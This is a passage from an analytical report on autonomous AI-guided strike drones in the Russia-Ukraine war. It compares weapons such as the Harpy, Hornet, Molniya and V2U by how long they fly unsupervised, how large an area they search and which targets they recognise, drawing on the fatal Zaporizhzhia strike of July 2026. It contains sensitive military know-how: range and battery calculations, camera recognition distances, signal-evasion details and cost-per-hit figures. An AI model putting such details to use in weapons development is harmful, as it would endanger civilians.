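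The same selection affects object classes. A unit has good reason to publish an attack on an ammunition truck but not one on a farmer's van, so a viewer who has seen hundreds of videos of military trucks might conclude that the software recognises only military trucks, even if its only class is "vehicle". The enemy may publish the missing cases, but it selects them for its own purposes and may not know which drone caused the damage.

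### Radio silence

Radio observers can sometimes record when a drone's video signal stops. If it stops 12 seconds before the explosion, the operator may have been unable to see the target for that time. But the drone might have flown behind a building that blocked the signal to the observers and not to the operator. Receivers in several places make this mistake less likely.

An observer with a standard drone detector could miss a drone's control signal and wrongly conclude that nobody was controlling it. According to Shumlianskyi, most of the frequencies the Hornet uses lie outside the bands that typical Russian drone detectors cover. Its control channel uses the same bands as common Russian two-way radios, where its weak signal is hard to pick out. A Russian blogger quoted by Modern Ghana said instead that the control signal is hard to distinguish from civilian Wi-Fi traffic.

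A drone can be under constant human control without transmitting by radio. Russia is testing a version of the Molniya, a cheap winged strike drone, that would trail an optical fibre back to its operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Its unsupervised time could be zero, so investigators should look for a spool or a length of fibre before they conclude that a radio-silent drone was flying unsupervised.

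### What a wreck can show

A battery gives a rough estimate of how long a drone could search. The Hornet battery that Shumlianskyi describes, drawing on Russian examinations of wrecks, stores about 1.56 million joules. The range in metres is approximately

range = E × k / W

where E is the energy in joules, W is the drone's weight in newtons, and k combines the quality of its wings with the efficiency of its motor and propeller. For a 15-kilogram drone and an assumed k of 7, one battery gives a range of 74 kilometres, only about half the Russian estimate of 130 to 145.

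The drone's weights may explain this. It weighs about 5 kilograms without battery or warhead and can carry a 5-kilogram payload. This leaves another 5 kilograms for batteries, enough for two of 1.9 kilograms each. Two batteries would give a range of 148 kilometres, or about an hour and a half of flight at 100 km/h. But k could be anywhere from 5 to 10, which would put the range between 106 and 212 kilometres.

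An onboard computer does not by itself show that software made the final choice of target. According to the Molfar and AIN study, a cheap computer the size of a credit card is enough to navigate by camera or follow a target the operator has chosen. A more powerful module, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, can also detect and classify possible targets. ArmyInform's *Enemy adapted the “Molniya” drone for Aerial Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a Molniya with two computers, one running Windows 11. The drone also carried a Starlink satellite terminal for video and control commands, so a person could have directed it throughout the flight.

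A missing antenna is stronger evidence, but explosions and fires can destroy antennas. If explosions destroyed every trace of the antenna in 30 percent of wrecks, one wreck without an antenna would prove little, but the chance of this happening in all of three wrecks would be under 3 percent. Investigators can also look for other signs of an antenna, such as a cable, a socket on the circuit board or a hole in the body.

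The wrecks investigators study are also a biased sample. Euromaidan Press reported that the AI version of the Molniya has a separate circuit that sets off an explosion when someone opens the top cover. Investigators learn most from drones in which both the warhead and this circuit failed. If the Russians fix the circuit in a newer version, most published wrecks will be of older versions.

### The V2U and its missing modem

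Dated wrecks of the V2U, a small winged Russian drone, show how its design changed during 2025. According to CSIS, the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July contained LTE modems, which connect to the mobile phone network. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, but they had a laser altimeter to help them fly low without satellite navigation. CSIS lists a Jetson Orin as the type's main computer.

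If the later wrecks were complete, the drones' operators could not have intervened after launch. The battery-powered V2U has an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres, so at an assumed 100 km/h it could fly unsupervised for up to 24 to 36 minutes. The petrol version can travel more than 100 kilometres, which would take over an hour at the same speed. The wrecks alone do not show whether these drones searched for targets or flew to fixed coordinates.

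CSIS also cites a May 2025 incident as evidence that V2U drones selected targets and made decisions as a group. Seven of them reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But wrecks from the following two months still contained modems, so an operator could have seen the same vehicles and civilians and redirected the drones over the phone network. A similar incident involving the later version would be much stronger evidence.

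The V2U's object classes are also unclear. CSIS reports that the drone runs YOLOv5, free recognition software that normally assigns each object a class, but also describes it as recognising vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by shape, motion and contrast rather than by classifying them. The class names in the recovered software would help resolve this.

### Recovered software

Software can contain exact values for all four quantities. A mission file might hold the corners of a search box and a limit of 600 seconds. Another file might list the permitted classes and specify what the drone does if the link fails. But these settings may apply to only one flight, because a crew can load a different box the next day.

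A list of recognisable classes can also mislead. Beskrestnov said that Russia's AI-equipped drones usually run YOLOv5, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*. The standard version of YOLOv5 recognises 80 everyday classes, including "person", "bus" and "giraffe", so finding "person" in a drone's files would not show that anyone intended it to attack people. "Propane tank" is not one of the 80, so if it appears in the files, someone probably trained the software to recognise propane tanks.

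Investigators often recover the hardware without readable software. Euromaidan Press reported that Russian forces have captured and taken apart a Hornet but did not obtain the software that makes it work. According to Modern Ghana, Russian volunteers wrote a 100-page report on its components. The report describes Qualcomm processors that can analyse pictures from several cameras, but identifying a processor does not show which objects the drone is allowed to attack.

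### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The investigation of the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia combined wreckage, radio observation and recovered software. The city is about 14 kilometres from the front, and Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniyas there since May. Ukrainian crews first shot some down in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reports that Beskrestnov said on 3 July that Russia had begun using them "en masse". The numbers were still small, with the Russians typically launching up to ten, according to sUAS News.

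Three days later, a Molniya from a group of about six approached the petrol station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe that it chose its exact target there by itself, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, The New York Times). DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) adds that it failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

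The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died later of their wounds. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that, if the drone was using such a system, these were the first documented civilian deaths caused by a self-targeting Russian drone.

Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. They found Jetson Orin computers but no antennas, and none of the drones in the group had been transmitting. Officials said the computer from the fatal strike was not encrypted, so they could see terrain images, which help a drone follow landmarks, and code showing which types of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

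The public evidence for these findings varies. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. The reporters saw two other drones that had not exploded.

| Finding | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Two other drones carried a Jetson Orin | Reporters photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model |
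| The fatal drone had the same computer and no antenna | Ukrainian investigators' account |
| The drones in its group were not transmitting | Ukrainian account |
| Its computer held terrain images and target types | Ukrainian officials' account |
| No person could stop it | Inference from the missing antennas and radio silence |
| It was heading for a propane tank | Inference from the target types and the flight towards the station |

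The readable code is good evidence of what the software could do. DroneXL also calls it proof of what the computer was doing, but the drone hit a wall before it reached a tank, so nobody observed its final choice. A drone flying to fixed coordinates at the station could have hit the same wall. DroneXL argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson, but the Jetson could have been comparing the terrain with the stored images, though a cheaper computer can do that too. The reported code for recognising propane tanks is therefore stronger evidence than the Jetson itself.

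The choice of target adds little evidence of machine authority. The city's acting mayor said that Russian drones hit its petrol stations 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, and Russia also had piloted Molniyas that could attack them.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which holds the wreckage and has an interest in showing that Russia lets software kill civilians. Nvidia has no obvious reason to support that claim, but it confirmed only which computer the photographs showed. DroneXL, Meduza and The Insider all drew on the Times article, so they do not independently confirm it. Ukraine could strengthen the case by publishing the full list of target types and photographs of the fatal drone's computer with its serial number.

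### Four values from one strike

If the drone had no radio link, its unsupervised time began at launch. It flew at least about 14 kilometres from the Russian side of the front, and Euromaidan Press lists the standard Molniya's declared range as up to 40 kilometres. At an assumed speed of 80 to 120 km/h, the flight lasted between 7 and 30 minutes, or 420 to 1,800 seconds.

The search area was small despite the distance, because people had selected the station. If the software could choose only among objects on a plot of 50 by 100 metres, the search area was 0.005 square kilometres. If it could choose any tank within 500 metres, the area was about 0.8 square kilometres. Counting the whole station as the designated target would give a search area of zero, but would hide the choice the software reportedly made.

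The drone needed 15 to 23 seconds to fly the last 500 metres at the assumed speeds. Its search probably lasted no longer than that, unless it had been circling. Nobody has reported how long it would have kept searching if it had found no tank.

Propane tanks are the only object class that officials have named. Kramer quotes them describing "types of targets", so the list may contain others. Local air defence officials said the tests had also been aimed at petrol pumps and military recruitment centres, but these may not all have been on the fatal drone's list.

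### A record with a grade for each value

A research record should preserve these differences in quality. It needs the drone's version, the date of the flight and a range for each of the four values. It should mark each range as capability, permission or use, and give each its own source and evidence grade. The following grades are one possible scheme.

| Grade | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A | Outsiders can check published material from the same attack or version |
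| B | Investigators examined the material but have not published it |
| C | A manufacturer, soldier or official made the claim without supporting material |
| D | The value depends on an assumption |

A value calculated from several pieces of evidence gets the lowest of their grades. The missing antenna in the fatal drone would get a B, but the drone's unsupervised flight time gets a D because it is calculated from an assumed speed.

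| Molniya without a control antenna, 6 July 2026 | Range | Kind of value | Source | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupervised time | 420–1,800 s | Use | Wreckage, distance to the front, assumed speed | D |
| Search area | 0.005–0.8 km² | Permission | Reported destination, assumed size | D |
| Search duration | Up to 23 s | Use | Assumed recognition distance and speed | D |
| Object classes | Propane tanks, perhaps others | Capability | Officials' reading of the code | B |

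Three of the four values get the lowest grade, although this strike has received far more scrutiny than most. The wide range for unsupervised flight time is still useful, because even its low end, 420 seconds, is many times longer than the final dive of an FPV drone. Knowing the exact speed would not change that comparison. If the drone had a hidden link, however, its unsupervised time could be close to zero. The record should list this possibility separately, because extending the range down to zero would suggest that every value in between is equally plausible.

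Conflicting figures also need separate entries. The Hornet's published ranges of 50, 145, 150 and 250 kilometres average about 149, which looks realistic but mixes different versions of the drone. An unknown value should stay blank, because a zero would mean that the drone does not search at all.

### Updates leave no mark on the drone

A record goes out of date when the software changes, even if the drone looks the same. Shumlianskyi reports that the Hornet's developers change its design promptly as they gain combat experience, and the deputy commander Okunev interviewed said his unit updates the software. According to RBC-Ukraine, the TFL-1 module has a green mode for manual tracking, a red mode for AI targeting and a blue mode that uses an enhanced neural network against armour. A photograph of the module does not show which mode the pilot used.

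The name "Molniya" covers several different systems. In October 2025, intercepted footage showed one locking onto a target automatically (Kohanets, *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*). CSIS found that the mass-produced versions follow a moving, high-contrast object that an operator has chosen, without recognising what it is. RBC-Ukraine reported that another version has a modem that connects it to a network of other drones. The version in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, and its software reportedly recognised propane tanks.

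The commander of Zaporizhzhia's air defences says the Russians are studying that system's mistakes to correct them. A later version may get around the building or have a longer list of targets. When researchers find evidence of a change, they should start a new record and keep the old one, dated by the attack rather than the article. The Times article appeared seven weeks after the strike, and Russia could already have been using different software by then.

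## Comparing drone generations from radar hunters to 2026

If strike drones have steadily gained machine authority, newer ones should score higher than older ones on all four measures. The comparison starts with two radar hunters, the HARM missile and the Harpy drone, and ends with the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

### Eight weapons side by side

"Up to" in the column for unsupervised time means the whole flight, which applies if nobody could reach the weapon after launch. The search area for the Harpy and the Hornet is the full circle within range, an outer limit far larger than any area a crew would draw. Their search durations assume that the search starts 100 kilometres from the launch site.

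Small drones with terminal guidance usually lock on from 150 to 1,000 metres, a distance they cover in 5 to 36 seconds at 100 km/h. The table gives a higher limit because Pavlov and Hunder, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a pilot who sets a point 2 to 3 kilometres from a car and lets the drone adjust to it. Flying 3 kilometres at that speed takes 108 seconds.

The upper limit for the V2U is based on a range of up to 80 kilometres, which the Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 for a Russian swarm drone. The institute did not name the drone, but the drone's Jetson computer, coloured wings and petrol-engined variant match the V2U.

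The Hornet has two rows, because Azov's rules allow far less than the software can do.

| Weapon | Unsupervised time | Search area | Search duration | Object classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARM | up to 4.5 min (capability, D) | 0 (use, C) | 0 (use, C) | none (use, C) |
| Harpy, 1990s version | up to 2.5 h (capability, D) | up to 720,000 km² (capability, D) | about 2 h (capability, D) | radars (capability, C) |
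| Small drone with terminal guidance, 2024–2026 | 0–108 s (capability, D) | 0 (use, C) | 0 (use, C) | none (use, C) |
| Bumblebee V1, 2026 | | 0 (capability, C) | 0 (capability, C) | none (capability, C) |
| Hornet, operator chooses, 2026 | 0–18 s (permission, D) | 0 (permission, C) | 0 (permission, C) | none (permission, C) |
| Hornet, automatic mode, 2026 | up to 1.5–2.5 h (capability, D) | up to 66,000–196,000 km² (capability, D) | 27–90 min (capability, D) | trucks and armoured vehicles, perhaps others (capability, C) |
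| Ten quadcopters, about mid-2024 | at least 10 min (use, C) | | | probably people and vehicles (permission, D) |
| V2U without modem, late 2025 | up to 24–48 min (capability, D) | | | |
| Molniya without antenna, July 2026 | 7–30 min (use, D) | 0.005–0.8 km² (permission, D) | up to 23 s (use, D) | propane tanks, perhaps others (capability, B) |

*A: outsiders can check published material. B: investigators examined unpublished material. C: a claim without supporting material. D: the value depends on an assumption. "None" means that a person picks the target.*

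None of the 30 filled cells is graded A, and only one is graded B. Five of the six empty cells are for the ten quadcopters and the V2U, which reportedly chose their own targets. A drone that sends back no video leaves little evidence of where and how long it searched.

### Three of the records date from the 1990s

The Harpy has the highest values in the table for search area and search duration, and only the Hornet's automatic mode might equal its unsupervised time. The later Harpy NG can search for even longer, with nine hours of endurance, but it too hunts radars. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had little authority compared with the Harpy, because it searched for seconds instead of hours, over an area no larger than a few city blocks.

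The result is the opposite if the comparison starts with the small drones that are most used in the war in Ukraine. Their operators choose every target, so their search area, search duration and number of target classes are all zero. The Zaporizhzhia Molniya exceeds them on all four measures. It flew unsupervised for at least 12 times the 36 seconds that a small drone needs to reach a target 1,000 metres away, and its software reportedly chose an object of a permitted class within a small area.

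The Molniya also allows a comparison within one type of aircraft. The mass-produced versions follow an object that an operator has marked, while the version without an antenna reportedly picked its own target. This is better evidence that machine authority has widened than a comparison between a quadcopter and a radar hunter, because the airframe and warhead stayed roughly the same.

Autonomy has widened on all four measures among cheap camera-guided drones since 2024, but not among strike drones as a whole since the 1990s. A graph of both the Harpy and the Molniya would show a decline in three of the measures, but without the Harpy it would show a steep rise.

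### Radars, trucks and people

The clearest difference between the Harpy and the newer drones is what they look for. A small calculation shows how much this matters.

Suppose a Harpy and a Hornet in automatic mode each begin to search 100 kilometres from their launch sites. The Harpy has 380 kilometres of flight left. If it detects radars up to 10 kilometres away on either side, it sweeps 7,600 square kilometres. The Hornet has up to 90 minutes left and sweeps 75 square kilometres, about one hundredth as much.

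Suppose the Hornet may attack any truck, the ground has 0.25 civilian trucks per square kilometre, and the drone's software recognises 85 percent of them. If the drone only reported trucks and kept flying, it would report about 16 civilian ones over 75 square kilometres (0.25 × 0.85 × 75). The Harpy would report as many civilian radars only if there were one that was switched on and matched its list for every 480 square kilometres, an area of about 22 by 22 kilometres. Few regions have airports that close together, though a busy shipping lane could have that many ships' radars.

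The truck density is invented, and a Hornet would find far fewer trucks on a road that the army has closed to civilians. But the example shows that a drone searching a hundredth of the area can still find more objects that match its target class if that class is common instead of rare.

People are even more common, and the evidence for them as a target class is the weakest. The table lists them only for the ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, and that entry relies on one man's account. In May, *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) cited aides to Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, as saying that Ukraine's technology mostly identified military equipment rather than soldiers. Fedorov's ministry had also opened a library of more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos to companies from allied countries that want to train AI models. Some of the footage shows how people run or hide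 as a drone approaches. A developer could use it to train software to detect people as a target class, or to recognise someone who is surrendering.

### Do the four values rise together?

The Hornet's automatic mode is the only recent entry that comes close to the Harpy on unsupervised flight time, search area and search duration while also targeting kinds of vehicles that civilians also drive. If crews used it without a link, it would pair the Harpy's long search with much more common targets, which would be a new combination. The row describes only capability, and no published account describes a Hornet searching a road for an hour and choosing a truck without human involvement.

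The other drones combine high values on some measures with low or unknown values on the rest. The ten quadcopters had the broadest target classes, but quadcopters usually fly for about half an hour, so their search must have been much shorter than a Harpy's. The Molniya flew unsupervised for minutes and searched for seconds.

Camera optics help to explain why the values can rise separately. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an AI programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" explained that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels in size. Scaleout's distance formula is d = f × H / h, where f is a lens constant, H is the object's real height and h is its height in pixels. If h is the smallest height the software can handle, d is the greatest distance at which it can recognise the object.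 If the software needs 12 pixels for a truck 3 metres high and f is 1,000, that distance is 250 metres. A longer lens with f at 4,000 extends it to 1,000 metres.

The strip of ground in view at that distance has the width

w = d × p / f = p × H / h

where p is the number of pixels across the picture. The lens constant f cancels out. With 1,280 pixels, the strip is 320 metres wide with either lens. The longer lens quadruples the distance at which the drone can lock on, and with it the longest possible hands-off time, but the drone sweeps no more ground per hour. To widen the strip, the developer needs a camera with more pixels or software that can manage with fewer pixels per truck.

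More pixels also need more computing power. According to the same article, a larger computer adds weight and drains the battery, which leaves less for the warhead or the flight. Improving recognition can therefore shorten the time a drone can search.

### What a cheaper computer changes

In the 1990s, Israel had a weapon that could search alone for hours. By 2026, volunteers and small companies could put the necessary computer into a drone made of cheap materials. Nvidia's Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, according to Kramer, and simpler guidance modules cost $50 to $100.

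Such a computer is worth its price only if it saves enough drones. The average cost of a hit is the price of one drone divided by the hit rate. The table combines hit rates that the think tank CSIS collected in Ukraine with an assumed price of $500 for a drone without guidance.

| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average pilot, no guidance | $500 | 15% | $3,333 |
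| Skilled pilot, no guidance | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
| Operator picks, $75 tracking module | $575 | 75% | $767 |
| Software picks, $300 computer | $800 | 75% | $1,067 |

The tracking module gives the cheapest hits, which may be one reason why terminal guidance spread first. The larger computer adds $300 per hit without improving the hit rate. An army would pay that mainly to do without the radio link or to free the pilot. This comparison holds only if software picks the right object as often as a person does, because the table's 75 percent comes from drones whose targets people chose.

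Pilots are scarce as well as expensive. "Walrus", a mathematician who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at once. Drones could also take off from farther away, which would protect their crews, a priority target for Russia's Rubicon drone units.

Large numbers can make up for the smaller area that each drone searches. One Hornet in automatic mode sweeps 75 square kilometres in the example, so a hundred of them sweep 7,500, almost exactly as much as one Harpy. A hundred is 1 percent of the Hornets that Ukraine used in three months. If those hundred looked for trucks and the Harpy for radars, the Hornets could attack up to a hundred objects and the Harpy one.

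### Tens of thousands of Bumblebees

Of the drones in the table with published delivery figures, the Bumblebee has been delivered in the largest numbers. It is an FPV quadcopter from Perennial Autonomy, which also makes the Hornet. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces received tens of thousands of Bumblebees over an undisclosed period, according to a source close to the company cited in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). The US Army was also assessing the drone for reconnaissance and for use against other drones.

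The drone's software identifies possible targets, "which the human operator then chooses from". The source said the company had intentionally not made the drone fully autonomous, because the company does not support fully autonomous selection or engagement of targets. If so, the search area is zero in every flight, however well the software recognizes targets.

Other descriptions allow for a larger role for the software. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a January summary of a New York Times report, lists the Bumblebee among drones that resist jamming and can attack without human intervention in the final stage. That fits the company's account, since an operator may pick the target before the link fails. The soldiers of the Khartia brigade went further, saying it could find a target from a database and attack "with or without" a pilot. If "without" means that no pilot chooses the target, the zeros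 in the Bumblebee's row are wrong. A test could settle this by flying a Bumblebee towards two dummy vehicles, cutting the link before anyone marks one, and seeing whether it attacks.

The company's stated policy is also hard to reconcile with accounts of the Hornet. A Janes reference work on uncrewed aircraft, which Rozouvan cites, describes the Hornet's optical system as one for autonomous detection, tracking and engagement, and the Azov officer said the whole process could run without a person. The policy may apply only to the Bumblebee, or it may describe how the company wants customers to use both drones. The Hornet's automatic mode may also do less than the officer suggested.

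### What "AI guidance" means for 10,000 Hornets

On 2 September 2026, a defence source confirmed to Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets over the previous three months, or about 110 a day. The source said most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

This could mean that an operator marked the truck and the software flew the last 300 to 500 metres, that the software proposed the truck and the operator approved it, or that the software chose the truck alone. The search area is zero in the first two cases and at least a whole section of road in the third. Azov's rules and the mission that Okunev watched support the first two. The figure of 10,000 therefore shows that AI guidance has become routine, but it is little evidence of whether operators or software choose the targets.

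Russian sources give conflicting impressions. A security source told TASS that most of the drones fly to their targets on programmed routes, while people still control some of those aimed at high-value targets. This describes how the drones navigate, but an operator can still pick the target once a drone has followed its programmed route to the area.

In July, the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin told Фещук (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, that the Americans had left choosing and destroying targets entirely to program code, so the drone could hit a bus full of children. In October, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), Kuzyakin said that the Hornet had no "smart" AI, only preset algorithms for navigation and recognition. The two statements are compatible, because a preset algorithm that attacks the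 first truck it recognises has as much authority as a more sophisticated one. But Kuzyakin works for the Russian side and offered no recovered software as evidence, and a Russian broadcaster has a reason to blame an American machine for strikes on civilians.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, argues that the operator's approval counts for little. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he called the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" and said the software's speed and authority almost always pressure the operator to agree with it. If a Hornet crew approved every truck the software proposed, the measured search area would be zero even though the software was in effect choosing the targets.

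The share of target proposals that operators reject would test whether they are exercising judgement. A unit that rejects one in five is exercising some, but a rejection rate near zero would be ambiguous, since good software searching a military road might propose only valid targets. Testers could insert false proposals and count how many the operators catch. No army has published such a count for the Hornet.

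### The most autonomous drone and the typical one

News reports mostly cover the most autonomous drone known at the time. A single trial can set a new record for autonomy, and the record never falls, so reported autonomy can rise even if the typical drone's does not.

Suppose an army uses 1,000 drones in a month. Operators choose the targets for 990 of them, and the other ten each search 6 square kilometres on their own. A year later, the army again uses 1,000 drones in a month, and 100 of them search on their own.

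| Measure of search area | First month | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest | 6 km² | 6 km² |
| Median (typical drone) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.06 km² | 0.6 km² |
| Share of drones that search alone | 1% | 10% |

Ten times as many drones now choose their own targets, but neither the most autonomous drone nor the typical one has changed. The share in the last row is the most informative figure, but neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes it.

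The available numbers count strikes, systems, companies and products, not unsupervised flight time, search area, search duration or target classes. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes but published no starting number, and the count includes drones that only follow a marked target. In August, the ministry's *Smart weapons* reported more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use against enemy targets and more than 200 Ukrainian companies producing AI-enabled drones. The government's online market for soldiers offered 46 AI products, including terminal guidance and recognition modules. The ministry wants every drone on the front line to have computer vision and AI, so in August some still had neither.

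On this evidence, the typical strike drone of late 2026 has a search area of zero, because an operator chooses the target. This is true of the Bumblebees, the Hornets under Azov's rules, the small drones with tracking modules and drones without any AI. But software increasingly replaces the pilot in the last stretch of the typical drone's flight.

### What the sceptics saw

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". Terminal guidance normally worked on long-range winged drones, but crews struggled to bring quadcopters within range of a target, and the drones had trouble following moving targets. FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both armies had turned to drones that trail an optical fibre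 and resist jamming without AI.

Most of these technical objections no longer hold, as the results of Ukraine's September 2026 test with moving vehicles show. An optical fibre still lets a person watch until impact, so its success removed some of the pressure to automate.

The institute's paper also contained evidence against its own verdict. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of its swarm drones a day, in groups of two to six, and the drones did not need an operator to authorise the final strike. At that rate, Russia would launch 2,700 to 4,500 in three months, yet the institute still counted this as testing. Its verdict depended on the meaning of "at scale" as well as on what the drones could do. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in the following weeks still had modems.

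By spring 2026, doubters had narrowed their claim to weapons that navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts and concluded that such weapons "don't exist yet". Jack described the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", in which software tracks, navigates or locks on but does not carry out the whole attack. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said the automatic decision-making component was still missing.

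The conclusion is too broad, because the Harpy has navigated, detected, selected and struck on its own since the 1990s. It makes more sense as a claim about drones that recognise objects by camera. Even for those drones, Walrus said in the same article that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. Walrus expected adoption to increase within 18 months.

The developers' better argument is about reliability. An officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces said AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets in battlefield tests that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, even though the developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said its model identified Russian vehicles with over 80 percent certainty and would soon equal the best pilots. That percentage is the software's confidence in its classification,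 so it does not measure how often the software misses targets, which was the officer's complaint.

A drone that misses many tanks can still be useful to an army with thousands of cheap drones. If the software recognises only half the tanks it passes, the army needs about twice as many flights to find the same number. Mistaking tractors for tanks is a more serious problem, and an army that worries about hitting its own vehicles has reason enough to keep an operator. As late as September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI helped drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator.

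### Trials in Zaporizhzhia and Crimea

Most of the evidence for the other reading has appeared since April 2026. That month, CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", the V2U, and called the change a qualitative departure from piloted drones. The analysts added that the V2U was independent only in narrow tasks at the front, not comprehensively autonomous. Their evidence that it operated without a link is stronger than their evidence that it chose its own targets.

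According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Russia has been testing AI-guided Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia since May, sending them in waves. Before the fatal strike of 6 July, Ukraine had found wrecks with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. One such wreck might be a damaged or badly assembled drone, but repeated finds suggest that the Russians meant the drones to fly without an operator.

Commentators disagree about which attack came first. Dubow (2026) suggests in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that Zaporizhzhia may be the first case of a Russian drone attacking entirely on the decisions of its onboard AI, although CSIS had attributed independent target selection to the V2U months earlier. CSIS also wrote in April that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", but its analyst Kateryna Bondar later described the Zaporizhzhia deaths as the first documented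 ones from a self-targeting Russian drone. The earlier casualties may have been injuries rather than deaths, or the evidence that the software chose the target may have been weaker. In either case, the date of the first such attack is uncertain by at least a year.

Ukraine has tested similar weapons. At the end of July, shortly after losing the post of defence minister, Fedorov told Kramer (2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*) about a drone that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Meduza noted that nobody had reported deaths from those strikes.

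Fedorov's account is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's promise because he had run the ministry during the trials and was describing actual strikes. But he has long promoted robotic warfare and named the weapon as something to work on in a future private-sector job. There is no published video, wreckage or description of the targets. In the table, the Crimean drone would have a search area above zero with a C for evidence, no figure for the area or search duration, and no list of target classes.

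The trials also appear to conflict with Ukraine's rules. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage. Nobody can verify a target through a drone that has no radio. The ministry may exempt tests, or may treat the choice of a military area in Crimea as sufficient verification. The same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how binding the prohibition is.

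Reports from the autumn suggest that soldiers are getting used to the technology. In October, RFE/RL's Ukrainian service headlined a report on Ukrainian units "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator." A quotation below the headline describes less autonomy than that. It says the AI sees a target from a kilometre away, when "you" may not see it at all, and guides the drone to it with a little square. The square is useful only if someone is watching a screen, but the quotation doesn't make clear whether that person only watches, as the pilot in the Swedish test did, or has to approve the target.

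The same month, President Volodymyr Zelensky warned that AI could radically change the battlefield within months and take over decisions there, according to RBC-Ukraine. The drones in Crimea and Zaporizhzhia make this plausible for some attacks. For the typical drone, Ukraine would have to change its rules or stop applying them, since the Hornets it launches, about a hundred a day, can already recognise trucks without a person.
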